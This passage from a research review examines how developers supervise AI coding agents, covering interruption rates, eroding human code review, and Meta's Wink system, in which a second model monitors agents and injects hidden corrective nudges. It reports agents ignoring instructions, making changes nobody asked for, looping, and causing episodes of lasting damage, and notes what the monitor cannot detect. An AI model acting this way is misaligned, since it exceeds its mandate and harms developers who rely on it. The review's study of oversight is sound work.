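| Tang and colleagues | Developers who publish their sessions, command line | Proven breakdowns | 5.1 per 100 turns |

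The studies report similar interruption rates, but their rates of pushback and proven breakdowns differ widely, mostly because of how the two are defined. Three messages about the same broken button count as three cases of pushback but may be only one breakdown, and a developer's change of mind counts as pushback but not as a breakdown. The stricter study also excluded anything that couldn't be proven from the transcript. Roughly speaking, 46% overestimates how often the agent was wrong, and 5% underestimates how often a developer had to say something.

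Session length also causes confusion, because a few long sessions raise the average. SWE-chat averages about 13 prompts per session, but Anthropic's typical session has four turns and the median command-line session in Tang and colleagues' data has five. One in twenty sessions in that data has 59 turns or more. If users object in half of their turns, an average SWE-chat session contains about six objections or interruptions, and a typical session perhaps two. Two is close to the scores of 1.4 to 2.2 from Wu and colleagues' simulated users, on tasks taken partly from the same collection.

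The sources seem to disagree on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

The studies' results probably differ because they count different things. Baumann and colleagues seem to count uses of a question tool that shows the user a set of options. Agents called it 8,601 times in the whole collection, or about four times per 100 prompts, which roughly fits the 3%. This method would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply, such as "Should I also update the tests?" Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts and work out why the agent had stopped. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying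 a vague request (13%), and asking for passwords or access (12%). Several of these stops wouldn't need the question tool.

The users differ too. SWE-chat's developers chose to publish their sessions, 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, and the most common type of user gives precise technical corrections. Agents may need to ask such users fewer questions. The kind of work also matters. Agents in SWE-chat stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when writing code and in 2.7% when explaining or testing it.

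### The time that checking takes

A developer who gives no feedback may have read every line of the code or none of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) could see which was the case at one software company, where they followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the developers to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they enter the project. The developers reached the target after ten months.

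Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle and couldn't keep up.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

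The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the share that went through without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many pull requests skipped human review. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. A measure of corrections per change would make this look like an improvement.

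The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the share that needed a fix after merging, but both quality measures depend on someone noticing the problem. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the agent patches that had passed the tests, often for reasons that would never lead to a revert. He and colleagues also note that the company had no limits on AI spending and was unusually keen on AI, so the gains elsewhere are probably smaller.

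Each change also takes more reading. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. When developers started using AI, the average review time for their pull requests rose by about 12%. That figure seems to be elapsed time, so it would include time spent waiting. None of these studies measures how long developers spent actively reviewing.

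Agents write longer patches outside this company too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, found that even agents' successful patches for SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human ones. They also argue that tests the agent writes along with the code can add to the user's work, since the user must check the tests too.

Less checking seems to let some security weaknesses through. In SWE-chat, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. A third of all the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside tools, so the count is a poor measure of how dangerous the code was. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in mixed sessions.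 Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny.

### Letting another model give the nudge

Some interventions require no knowledge of the developer's wishes, such as stopping an agent that keeps rereading the same file. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, built a system at Meta that makes such interventions automatically. A second LLM reads the agent's record at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, it inserts a short instruction into the conversation, such as a reminder of the original task or the right arguments for a tool. The developer doesn't see the message.

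The researchers first looked for problems in about 43,000 sequences of agent work from Meta's internal coding assistant, and found at least one in 29% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of the sequences, repeatedly misused tools in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7%, and got stuck in loops in 5%.

The agent recovered in 91% of cases when Wink stepped in once and in 79% when it stepped in several times. An LLM judge counted a recovery if the problem didn't return within the next 15 steps and the agent made progress, so a recovery doesn't mean that the agent finished the task correctly. Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues saw when a nudge arrived late.

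Their comparisons with a control group give a better idea of what the nudges achieved. In one, the second LLM flagged a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it watched agents silently and in 15.1% when it nudged them. The other was a 15-day live experiment on half of the assistant's traffic. With nudges, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. Both differences were statistically significant. At the Anthropic staff's rate of 3.3 interventions per session, a 4.2% reduction would save one intervention in about seven sessions.

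This effect is small, but it is the only one of these field results that comes from a randomized comparison. The experiment didn't measure whether the final code was better, so some of the avoided interventions could have been useful.

Among the failed nudges that the researchers examined by hand, the agent ignored the instruction in 37% and stopped work too early in 22%. When an agent had drifted from the request, a nudge could also make it stop and ask the user a question, which may be justified but adds a user turn.

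The second LLM also has access only to the conversation. It can detect that the agent ignored an instruction, the largest group in Tang and colleagues' data, but it can't tell that the developer wanted numbered pages if the developer never said so.

### Fewer interventions or better ones

Many researchers treat a drop in interventions as progress, and it clearly is when developers no longer have to stop loops or fix malformed commands. Anthropic also argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours with Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds. As Anthropic acknowledges, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the five hours measure how hard the task is for a person and the 45 seconds measure how long the model runs.

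Wang and colleagues think autonomy is the wrong goal. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts to code on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding. In their view, harder benchmarks won't fix this because they don't include a user. They want researchers to measure whether an agent understands the request, lets the user steer at the right moments, produces work the user can check, and learns from one session to the next.

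One answer to the objection that AI will soon write all code is that the work will move to specifying and judging programs. Anthropic's finding that users make most of the planning decisions fits this argument. But the finding is an average over seven months, and it can't show that users will keep making those decisions once agents know a project as well as the users do.

Another objection is that work on interaction can wait because better models will collaborate better. Wang and colleagues reply that GPT-3 became the far more usable ChatGPT only after training on human preferences. The evidence from Meta is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.2% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, but loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6% and tool failures stayed the same.

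Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which people and agents both wrote code cost a median of $0.92 per 100 committed lines, against $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything. They suggest that the push for full autonomy may be counterproductive. But their calculation divides the cost of the AI by all committed lines, including those that people typed themselves, so mixed sessions would look cheaper even if the agent were no more efficient in them. It also leaves out the cost of the person's time.

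For checkable work, Wang and colleagues propose scoring how often the user's verdict on a program is correct. This measure has a similar weakness. If 95% of an agent's changes are right, a user who approves everything unread scores 95% and catches none of the errors. This matters because the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues silently approved a growing number of changes. It would be better to measure separately how many of the wrong programs users catch.

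Both sides accept that approving every action is a poor way to supervise. Anthropic advises against rules requiring it and says the important thing is that people can step in when it matters. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes agents that learn from each developer how much they may do without asking, depending on the stakes and how much the developer has come to trust them. For this to work, agents would need to judge the stakes well, and the eleven episodes of lasting damage in Tang and colleagues' data suggest that some agents misjudged them.
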